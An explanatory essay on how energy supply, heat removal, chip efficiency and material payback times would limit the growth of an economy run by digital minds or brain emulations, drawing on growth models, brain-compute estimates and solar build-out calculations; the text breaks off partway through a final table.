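# Energy, heat and material limits on the growth of a digital-mind economy

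## What is a digital-mind economy, and why would physical limits matter to it?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an artificial intelligence that engineers built from scratch or a copy of a human brain. To make such a copy, someone would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson calls this copy a brain emulation, or "em". A good enough em would behave much as the original person does, and an employer could talk to it and give it a job. Nobody has made one yet. A digital-mind economy is one in which digital minds do most of the work.

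Economists who write about such an economy mostly expect it to grow faster than ours because its workers could be copied. Today, factories can make a new lathe in weeks, but a new machinist takes about twenty years to raise and train. When machines multiply and the people who run them do not, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and growth depends on better methods. Digital minds are files that can be copied onto new computers, so factories could add workers as fast as they add machines. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson guessed that the first emulation would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it perhaps millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

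### Hanson's growth forecasts

Hanson's early estimate came from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), which modifies a simple textbook model of growth so that machines can replace workers. He chose inputs that he considered conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years. Without machine workers, the model economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, much like the real one. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Modest changes to the inputs change the result considerably. Increasing the shares of output that go to labour and capital by 20% brings the doubling time below six months, and reserving some jobs for humans lengthens it to 27 months.

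The model has no term for energy, ore or heat, and Hanson assumed that new machines appear instantly and never wear out. The 18-month figure therefore cannot show whether a real economy would meet physical obstacles. Hanson also projected from historical trends, with wide uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but that date has passed without the change.

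In the 2008 article, he estimated from history that the number of human hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming population every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years or so. Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before it. If a third transition followed the pattern, he wrote, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. Dividing 15 years by his multiples gives a longer range, from about three weeks to three months. He added that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of the first clear departure from trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

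Two past transitions are weak evidence for a forecast, and the data for the older one are mostly guesswork. Hanson acknowledged this but thought it foolish to ignore the pattern altogether.

By 2015 he was putting more weight on the mechanism. He argued that an em economy might double in a month, a week or even less, because its labour and capital can grow together. He accepted that raw materials and real estate on Earth would eventually run out, but said that ems had "enormous room to grow" before such limits mattered much and that they did not need a living biosphere as people do. He did not say how many times the economy could double before reaching those limits.

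In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimated that an em economy would double every few weeks. He based this partly on the historical trend and partly on how long present-day factories take to produce their own mass in goods. He expected the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaced it. At one doubling a month, that is 12 to 24 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 4,000 to 17 million. He also assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. Progress since then has made that order of events doubtful, but the growth argument requires only machines that can do most mental work as well as people do. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson predicted more loosely that, sometime in the next few centuries, the economy would go through a transition of about a decade and then double every few months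 or faster.

Others have reached similar figures. Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, expects growth to depend on how quickly the whole machine economy can copy its components. The introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, suggests that a copy every few months could be a conservative estimate, because some living things replicate in days. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* allows that a physical workforce could eventually double in days or weeks.

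Many economists expect much less. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth but thinks "weak links" will probably slow the acceleration. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had at their disposal in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because the tasks that computers do not speed up hold back the rest. The disagreement is partly about whether machines will ever take over every task. Even if they do, energy, materials or heat removal could still be the weakest link, and copying more labour would not by itself remove those limits.

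### Counting in doublings

A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each period takes a fixed time to double. At a continuous growth rate r, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by r, so a quantity growing at 45% a year, as in Hanson's model, doubles about every year and a half. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by a little over a million.

Hanson counted ten doublings of the industrial economy from its beginnings to 2008. The million-fold rise he thought possible within two years would take twenty doublings, an average of one every five weeks.

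An economy that can grow to R times its present size has log₂ R doublings left, so room for a thousand-fold expansion allows about ten doublings. If the limit turns out to be twice as high, the economy gets one more doubling, and even a limit a thousand times higher adds only about ten.

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Al Bartlett illustrated the point with imaginary bacteria that double every minute. A single cell is placed in a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is only 3% full, so a shortage of space would still seem far off. At 11:59 it is half full. If the bacteria then found three more empty bottles, their total space would quadruple, but they would fill all four bottles by 12:02.

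This is why "enormous room" needs a number. An economy that doubles every month would use up even the room to grow a thousandfold in ten months. Rough estimates will do, because an error of a factor of four in the size of a limit changes the answer by only two doublings.

An economy can double the value of its output without doubling its use of power or metal if it produces more with each unit. Much of modern growth has come from better methods, but Hanson expects innovation to matter less in the em economy, with most growth coming from adding workers and machines. That kind of growth requires more hardware, which needs materials, electricity and cooling. Efficiency gains can still add doublings of output, but these have to be counted separately from doublings of hardware.

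### Limits on speed, stocks and flows

Physical limits can restrict how quickly an economy doubles, how much it can ever extract, or how large it can be at any one time.

Even if labour were free, the time machines take to make more machines would limit how fast the economy could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) estimates this limit using US government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. It assumes that the economy reinvests everything and shifts towards the industries that matter most for copying itself, mainly construction, machinery and metals. With free labour and factories running as they do today, the economy would double in 1.1 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week, it would double in six months. Including the cost of the robots and computers that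 replace the workers lengthens the 1.1 years to only 1.2.

Binder then added higher mining and energy costs and the time needed to build factories. With plants running around the clock and still nothing set aside for consumption, he got doubling times between nine months and 1.2 years. He held technology fixed apart from the automation itself, so anyone who expects rapid invention can treat these figures as conservative.

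They are still roughly ten times longer than the few weeks in *The Age of Em*, although Hanson also started from how fast factories reproduce. Part of the gap probably comes from what each estimate included. A factory can turn out its own weight in goods long before the mines, mills, power stations and buildings behind it have been duplicated. Energy payback time also limits how fast power equipment can reproduce. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines it as the time a system must run to produce the energy used to build it.

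Ores and oil, by contrast, are finite stocks. Under steady exponential growth, an economy uses as much of them in each doubling time as in all its earlier history, so a resource that is half gone lasts only one more doubling. Binder estimates that roughly half of the recoverable oil has already been extracted, and he calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large (two doublings) would largely exhaust the reserves. Metals are less of a constraint because, unlike burnt oil, they remain in the machines and can be recycled. Miners can also turn to poorer deposits at a higher cost, and manufacturers can switch materials. A shortage of one stock is therefore more likely to raise costs and force a substitution than to stop growth.

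Sunlight and heat loss are flows. The Sun delivers energy to the Earth at a nearly constant rate, which exploration cannot increase. A city or a planet can shed heat only at a certain rate for a given temperature, so the limit depends on the highest temperature its inhabitants and their machines can tolerate. An economy that reaches a flow limit cannot double its power use again, but it can run at that level indefinitely because the same sunlight arrives and the same heat can leave each day.

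Speed limits thus affect when growth ends more than whether it ends. If an economy has room for ten doublings, it would reach that limit in about a decade at Binder's pace and in under a year at Hanson's, but it would stop at the same size either way.

### Why computers turn electricity into heat

A digital-mind economy would run into the limit on heat loss more directly than most economies, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A crane leaves some of its energy in the load it lifts, and a smelter leaves some in the metal, but the result of a calculation is a pattern of charges that holds a negligible amount of energy. A processor works by moving electric charge on and off billions of tiny switches, and the resistance of the circuits turns the energy of that movement into heat.

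O'Reilly's *Cooling Your Data Center* puts the exception at a few watts, which leave the building as signals on the data lines, while a single rack of servers can draw 10 kilowatts.

Better engineering can still greatly reduce the heat per calculation. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Actual energy use exceeds this limit by orders of magnitude. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* that a real computer has to finish in a finite time and keep to a regular clock, and that each constraint produces heat beyond the minimum. An ordinary chip that is ten times more efficient does ten times as much computing with the same power, but it still turns all of that power into heat.

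Heat is already a problem for AI data centres. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, cite an estimate of up to 130 kilowatts per rack for the next generation, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, and note that projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts are becoming common. Liquid cooling can move that heat out of the rack and the building, but it doesn't eliminate it. If hardware efficiency stays the same, a thousand times as many digital minds would produce a thousand times as much heat.

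## How much power does one digital mind need?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what a resting body uses. Estimating the same figure for a digital mind requires knowing how many calculations it needs each second and how much energy a computer uses for each one. Chip makers publish good data on energy use, but estimates of the computing needed differ by many orders of magnitude.

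### How much computing matches a brain?

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how many operations per second a computer would need to do any task a brain can, given the right software. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

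Carlsmith's main method adds up the work of the brain's 10¹¹ or so neurons. Each neuron receives signals from others across junctions called synapses, and at any moment it either fires an electrical pulse or doesn't. If one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds is enough to model this, the whole brain needs 10¹³ operations a second. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many real firing patterns with two equations, takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ a second for the brain. The older Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the cell membrane, brings the total to about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith got the same range from a separate count of the signals that cross synapses.

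Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley figure was higher than necessary. Simpler models predict the firing of real neurons fairly well, and artificial neural networks do complex tasks with even simpler units. But a deep network that imitates one very detailed neuron model would need about 10²¹ operations a second when scaled up to a brain, which is some evidence against his view. Carlsmith is not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures.

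In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to run a copy of a particular brain. The estimate rises steeply with the biological detail in the copy. A model of whole populations of neurons would need 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a network of individual spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸. Simulating the electrical state of each small segment of every neuron would take 10²², adding the cell's metabolism would take 10²⁵, and following single molecules would take 10⁴³. Nobody knows which level is enough. Carlsmith reports that an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation found a consensus somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolism, but the attendees were not a random sample.

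Much of the thousandfold gap between Carlsmith's central figure and the roadmap's spiking network seems to come from how often connections are updated. The roadmap updates all 10¹⁵ connections a thousand times a second. If a typical neuron fires about once a second, a program that updates a connection only when a pulse arrives makes about a thousandth as many updates. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that this would help much in a densely connected network. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, expect it to cut the computing by a few orders of magnitude, although the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

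The same report, written seventeen years after the roadmap, calls hardware requirements "radically uncertain". It works through two cases, one with very simple neurons and one with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons divided into five segments. In both, simulating a human brain would need a large cluster of AI chips, but no larger than the biggest that companies have already built. Neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that form new memories, so a worker built this way could not learn its job.

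### From operations to watts

For his model of an automated economy, Binder assumed a server with eight AI chips that performs about 30 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts, or 400 watts for every 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith's central estimate is that one brain-equivalent (the computing that does the work of one human brain) takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would draw 400 watts, twenty times as much as the brain itself. If it takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, it would draw 400 kilowatts, and at 10²² it would draw 4 gigawatts, about as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. Simulating a single mind down to its metabolism would take 4 terawatts, a fifth of world power use. A large em economy therefore requires either that the coarser models be good enough or that hardware become much better.

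The best chips of 2026 lower these figures somewhat. The chip designer NVIDIA states that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors can perform 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is 143 watts per 10¹⁵ operations a second, nearly three times better than Binder's server. Precision matters about as much as the generation of chip. For the same number of operations a second, the site uses 71 watts with 4-bit numbers and 625 watts with 16-bit ones. AI models can often use low-precision numbers, but Zanichelli and colleagues assumed 16-bit arithmetic for brain emulation.

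All of these are peak figures, for chips that never wait for data. In practice, moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules (5 × 10⁻¹² joules) to read a single bit from main memory. At those rates, fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as doing one operation on it.

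The energy needed to read data from memory could be a serious problem for ems. The 2008 roadmap sets aside 64 bits to describe each connection between neurons. Reading those bits once a second for 10¹⁵ connections would take about 320 kilowatts before the computer did any arithmetic, so counting only operations could understate the power an emulation needs. Data centres that serve AI models avoid most of this energy use by using each number they fetch for many requests at once. Copies of one em could share data in the same way at first, but their connections would diverge as they learned.

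Actual brain simulations also suggest more than 400 watts. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a human-scale model that ran on 14,000 chips. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, as in Binder's server, the simulation used about 20 megawatts. Its programmers were doing research and had little reason to save power, so the figure is better evidence about current software than about how much power an em would need.

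Better handling of data can also bring large gains. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its Vera Rubin systems as from the previous generation when running AI agents (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). On a standard benchmark for training models, NVIDIA (2026) reports at most a twofold speed-up. Raw arithmetic has not improved thirtyfold in one generation, so most of the gain for agents probably comes from memory, communication between chips, and software suited to long documents.

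Two adjustments make a digital worker look cheaper or dearer than its running power suggests. Human employees work about 2,000 hours a year, and a computer can run for all 8,760. One brain-equivalent could thus do the work of more than four employees, which brings Binder's 400 watts down to about 90 watts per job. (Running a mind faster makes no difference here, because the power and the work rise together.)

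Training adds to the power each digital mind needs. In the Forethought research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that training a model two generations after GPT-4 takes 10²⁹ operations. At Vera Rubin's peak 8-bit efficiency, that would require about 450 megawatts for a year. Spread over a million copies that each work for a year, training would add 450 watts per copy, more than the copy uses to run. Over a billion copies, it would add less than half a watt.

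### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat a computer must release to erase a bit. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible physical states, and erasing it forces both into one. The laws of physics preserve the distinction between different histories, so the distinction lost from the bit ends up as extra disorder in the surroundings. At absolute temperature T, this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

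Ordinary chips constantly erase bits because of how their logic works. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms (2016)* gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't record which. Reversible computing gets below the limit by keeping enough information to run each step backwards.

Davidson and colleagues assume that one 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, and they allow a little more for the steps in between. A mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would then erase 10¹⁶ bits a second and release at least 29 microwatts of heat. The brain uses 20 watts, about 700,000 times as much. At 10¹⁸ operations a second the minimum is 29 milliwatts, and it reaches 20 watts only at about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

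The limit also roughly caps how much computing the brain can do. At body temperature, 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith used this kind of argument as one of his four methods. He did not consider it airtight, but several of the experts he spoke to were confident in it, and it suggests that the roadmap's most detailed levels involve more computing than the brain's work requires.

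### Why ordinary chips stay far above the limit

Nearly all processors use CMOS technology, in which a transistor holds a bit as electric charge behind an energy barrier. Heat makes the charge jitter, and in a simple model the chance that it crosses a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). A barrier of kT ln 2 therefore fails half the time, making the stored bit useless. An NVIDIA H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so there are more than 10²⁰ chances for an error each second. Keeping errors to about one a week requires a barrier of around 60 kT. A conventional circuit loses that energy as heat each time it discharges the transistor. Ho and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a reliable switch, about 10 to 200 times the Landauer limit.

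One operation also requires many transistors to switch. A bare circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. A real chip also needs circuits to fetch instructions and synchronize its parts. Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switching events per operation in an ideal processor.

A chip's wires probably use more energy than its transistors. Sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has hardly changed in one or two decades even as transistors shrank. At 0.65 volts, charging one millimetre of wire takes about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or about 15 million times the Landauer limit. Making wires thinner or spacing them further apart can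 lower their capacitance, but thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly, and wider spacing makes the chip larger. Transistors also leak a little current when idle, which adds up across billions of them.

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit of CMOS efficiency from the energy used by switching, wiring and leakage. Their limit is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors, and they aimed to be accurate to within a factor of ten. At that limit, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would draw about 0.2 watts.

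### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If evolution had already brought the brain near the physical limit of energy efficiency, engineers could not expect to run a mind on much less than the brain's 20 watts. The blogger Jacob Cannell has argued something close to this, disagreeing with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell bases this on the energy that reliable bits and wires require, and on how synapses combine signals of varying strength, which he thinks takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules for the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication.

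*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that thermodynamics does not impose any of these energy requirements. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a suitable circuit could recover most of that energy and lose only kT ln 2. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to release only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, roughly 1/20,000 of Cannell's figure. In the comments, Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which do not recover the energy, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

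Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Cannell depends on how much computing the brain does. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule. That is about seven times as many as Vera Rubin gets with 8-bit numbers, but almost a hundred times below the CMOS ceiling and close to a million times below the Landauer limit, much as Yudkowsky said. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the brain would be almost exactly at the CMOS ceiling, and Cannell would be right about conventional hardware. Carlsmith's estimates favour the lower figure, but not by enough to settle the question.

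### Doublings of minds per watt

Davidson and colleagues adopt 200-fold as the possible efficiency gain for chips of the present kind. That is 7.6 doublings, and it would let the same electricity run 200 times as many minds. They estimate that the Landauer limit is about 6.5 orders of magnitude away, or nearly 22 doublings, but no known conventional design could cover most of that distance.

The first of these figures has not shrunk much since 2023. When all the power a site uses is counted, Vera Rubin performs 1.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, which is a factor of about 340, or 8.4 doublings, below the CMOS ceiling. The number is larger because site power includes networking and cooling, not because chips have become worse. If the ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of doublings left would rise or fall by about three.

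The table gives the power one mind needs at several levels of computing. The first two hardware columns use 8-bit arithmetic and the CMOS column uses 4-bit, so part of the CMOS column's apparent gain comes from lower numerical precision.

| Operations per second | Basis | Binder's server | Vera Rubin site | CMOS ceiling | Landauer floor, 10 erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low | 4 W | 1.4 W | 2 mW | 0.3 µW |
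| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, central | 400 W | 143 W | 0.2 W | 29 µW |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high | 40 kW | 14 kW | 21 W | 3 mW |
| 10¹⁸ | Roadmap, spiking network | 400 kW | 143 kW | 210 W | 29 mW |
| 10²² | Roadmap, electrical detail | 4 GW | 1.4 GW | 2 MW | 290 W |
| 10²⁵ | Roadmap, metabolism | 4 TW | 1.4 TW | 2 GW | 290 kW |

Uncertainty about how much computing a mind needs is larger than the remaining room to improve chips. If a mind needs 10¹⁸ operations a second rather than 10¹⁵, the same power supports a population about 1,000 times (ten doublings) smaller. That factor exceeds all the improvement in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect from CMOS. Better software could offset some of the difference. Carlsmith stresses that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so an AI designed from scratch may need far less computing than an em.

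Chip efficiency has also improved slowly compared with the growth forecasts. According to Ho and colleagues, operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and have doubled about every 2.7 years since. At the recent pace, 8.4 doublings would take about 23 years. AI researchers might shorten that considerably, but chips could not improve further once they reached the ceiling. If the number of digital minds doubled every year over those 23 years, better chips would account for about eight doublings, and the other 15 would have to come from more electricity.

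## How fast can the power supply grow?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) compiles energy statistics for its member governments. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That would run about 140 million digital minds at 400 watts each, the power Binder's server uses per brain-equivalent. Data centres used 17% more electricity than the year before, and those built for AI used 50% more. The IEA expects data-centre use to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

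A quantity growing 17% a year doubles in 4.4 years, and one growing 50% a year doubles in 1.7 years. World electricity use grows far more slowly. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts it at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 and forecasts 3.8% growth in 2027, a rate that would double it in about 19 years. Data centres can grow faster than the grid for a while because they still use little of its power. But if their consumption doubled every year, they would need all of today's electricity within six years, so total supply would have to grow faster too.

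### What delays new power today

The six-year timeline in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows six bottlenecks for new data centres: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that buyers now wait five to seven years for a new turbine.

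The cost of electricity matters less to AI companies than how long they wait for it. IEA (2026) estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. A company with that much money in chips would pay well above the normal price for electricity to switch them on sooner. Some US developers are therefore building their own gas plants. To supply a data centre reliably, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, and they have to join the same queue for turbines as other buyers.

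Shortages of turbines, transformers and memory chips are physical limits, because factories can make only so many each year and expanding a factory takes equipment and labour. Permits, local opposition and grid-connection rules are institutional limits. Crosier and colleagues note that wind and solar farms are the fastest way to add capacity, but permits, politics and local opposition can delay them for years. New transmission lines face both kinds of delay, since a company needs permission for the route and then has to build the line.

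High prices do not always bring new supply either. Crosier and colleagues modelled the Texas grid with data-centre demand growing by 6 gigawatts a year. In their model, the wholesale price doubles in ten years if nobody builds new power plants. That should attract investors, but each new plant lowers the price that every plant earns, including those the investor already owns, so an investor may stop building while demand is still rising. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, but its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about half a gigawatt of new capacity.

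Robots could staff turbine factories and put up power lines, but they could not issue permits. Shulman expects governments to become more willing to issue them as the rewards grow, and he points to the speed of construction in China and Dubai. Today's queues are good evidence that the first few doublings would go more slowly than engineering allows, but they are little help in estimating the fastest rate that machines could achieve.

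### Energy payback time

A power source's embodied energy is the energy needed to build it. For a solar panel, this includes the energy to mine and refine the materials, shape them, and install the panel. In Binder's example, a panel takes 100 megajoules to build and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so it takes ten days to deliver the energy used to build it. This period is called its energy payback time.

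If an economy runs on these panels alone and uses all their output to make more, each panel provides the energy for a tenth of a new one every day, so the fleet can grow by at most 10% a day. In general, if the energy payback time is T, the growth rate cannot exceed 1/T and the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.69T, or about a week in this example. More workers or money would raise the limit only if they reduced the energy needed to make each panel or increased its output. A new energy source can grow faster than this while it is small, because its makers can use power from older sources, but the economy's total energy supply cannot, because it has no outside source to draw on.

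Running digital minds also takes energy, which leaves less for making panels. If an economy puts a fraction s of its energy into expanding the power supply, the supply can grow no faster than s/T. An economy that used half its power for computing would therefore take at least twice as long to double its power supply.

### Binder's input-output method

Binder, a physicist by training according to Forethought, applies the same reasoning to everything an economy makes. Steel mills contain steel and machine tools are made with machine tools, so every sector has its own payback time.

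His calculation uses the same US tables as his growth estimates and again sets nothing aside for consumption. All output then goes to supplies that other producers use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, or new equipment.

In a hypothetical economy with a single product, each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacement parts, which leaves 40 cents for expansion. If it takes 80 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the economy can expand its equipment by half each year, so its growth rate is 0.5 a year.

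With hundreds of products, the balance becomes a set of equations:

(I − A − D)x = λBx

Here x lists the output of every sector, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. A holds the inputs per unit of output, D the replacement parts, and B the equipment required. The solution gives the highest growth rate, λ, that all sectors can sustain together, and the mix of sectors that achieves it. Economists call λ the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

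Binder then replaces human labour with two new sectors, one that builds robots and one that sells computing. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body can do the work of about four people, because it works day and night. In his energy calculations, he also leaves out buildings and equipment that serve only human workers and assumes that factories run at the rate they could reach in an emergency.

With present techniques and today's mix of energy sources, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. The author's earlier range for the doubling time was longer, at nine months to 1.2 years, partly because it included the equipment that serves human workers.

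The growth rate falls to 0.48 a year if the economy runs on electricity from today's solar panels, and the doubling time rises to about 17 months. Solar power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, counting everything its supply chain uses. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the rest of the economy's needs reduce it further. The other sectors Binder lists have much shorter payback times of about a month for machine tools, 19 days for iron and steel, and ten days for computing.

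Even if energy were free, the growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because the economy would still need to copy its steel mills and machine tools.

These rates describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries. The real US economy produces too many services and consumer goods, and Binder estimates that shifting to that mix would take several years. The tables also average very different factories together and treat production methods as fixed. The results do not seem peculiar to the United States, since Binder got comparable ones when he repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries with coarser data.

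### A solar system designed to copy itself

Solar power is the obvious candidate for improvement. According to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026), it contributed more than any other source to the growth of world energy supply in 2025. Binder also considered fossil fuels and nuclear power, which in principle could return the energy invested in them about as fast as solar. But fossil fuels run out and warm the climate, and nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

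He asked how short the payback time could become if engineers designed the whole system for rapid copying. He allowed for decades of engineering progress but excluded machines that assemble products atom by atom.

Little energy can be saved on each kilogram of material, because chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that much. Binder's design saves energy mainly by using less material. Most of the mass of today's panels helps them survive decades outdoors, whereas his parts only have to last a year.

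Replacing panels that last only a year takes very little energy while the fleet is growing rapidly. If the fleet doubles every month, panels from a year ago make up less than a thousandth of the total. Once growth stopped, the economy would have to replace the entire fleet every year. If each panel takes ten days to generate the energy needed to make it, replacement would use about 3% of the fleet's output.

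Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a micrometre thick. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared. Binder expects the film to convert about 25% of sunlight into electricity, compared with a laboratory record of 28% for this type of cell. At a sunny site, one square metre would average 40 watts over day and night. Making that square metre of film takes about 4 megajoules, which it would generate in a little over a day. This counts the film alone.

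Making the equipment that moves the power takes more energy than making the equipment that captures it. Copper cables carry the current from the panels to a converter, which raises the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to the users. If the users are 1,000 kilometres away, this transmission equipment accounts for nearly two-thirds of the system's embodied energy.

Binder chose iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, which rusts in air and releases energy when the battery discharges. The battery returns only about 55% of the electricity used to charge it, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion, but the ore takes almost no energy to obtain. A lithium-ion battery needs roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. Batteries also reduce the metal needed for long power lines. Without them, a line has to be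 thick enough for the midday peak but carries nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal for the same average power.

Altogether, the system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission has a payback time of 10.4 days. This falls to 4.3 days with users next to the panels and rises to 28 days at 3,000 kilometres. A digital-mind economy could keep many transmission distances short, because a data centre can stand beside its solar field and exchange data with the rest of the world by cable, though there is less choice about where to put mines and smelters.

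The build-out would also need large amounts of metal, but Binder finds that only a few minor elements would run short enough to need substitutes before solar power reached many times today's world power use.

### Factories and delays

Building factories takes energy, and this matters much more when growth is rapid. If factories took no energy to build, a payback time of 10.4 days would let the power supply double in about a week.

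Building a cell that smelts aluminium for power lines takes about 2.6 terajoules. The cell makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, with an embodied energy of about 62 terajoules, so in 16 days it makes metal that embodies as much energy as the cell's construction took. If the cell runs for many years, its construction adds almost nothing to the energy cost of the metal. In a fast-growing economy, however, most cells are new. At a growth rate of r, the average age of equipment is 1/r. If the economy grows by 10% a day, the average cell has run for only ten days, and building the cells more than doubles the energy cost of the metal.

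Binder estimated this extra cost for the 36 processes needed to build the system and combined them in one equation:

r(T + Kr) = 1

T is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days, and K measures the energy tied up in the factories. For this design K is 154 days squared, which gives Kr in days. The equation gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, so the system doubles in 13 days instead of seven.

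Delays lengthen the doubling time further, because energy put into a panel yields nothing until the panel is running. Most materials take only hours to process, but refining copper or nickel takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning. Binder also allowed two to three weeks to build most factories and up to five weeks for the hottest ones, whose linings crack if they heat up too quickly. With these delays, the doubling time rises to 16 days.

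| Design | Payback time, without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
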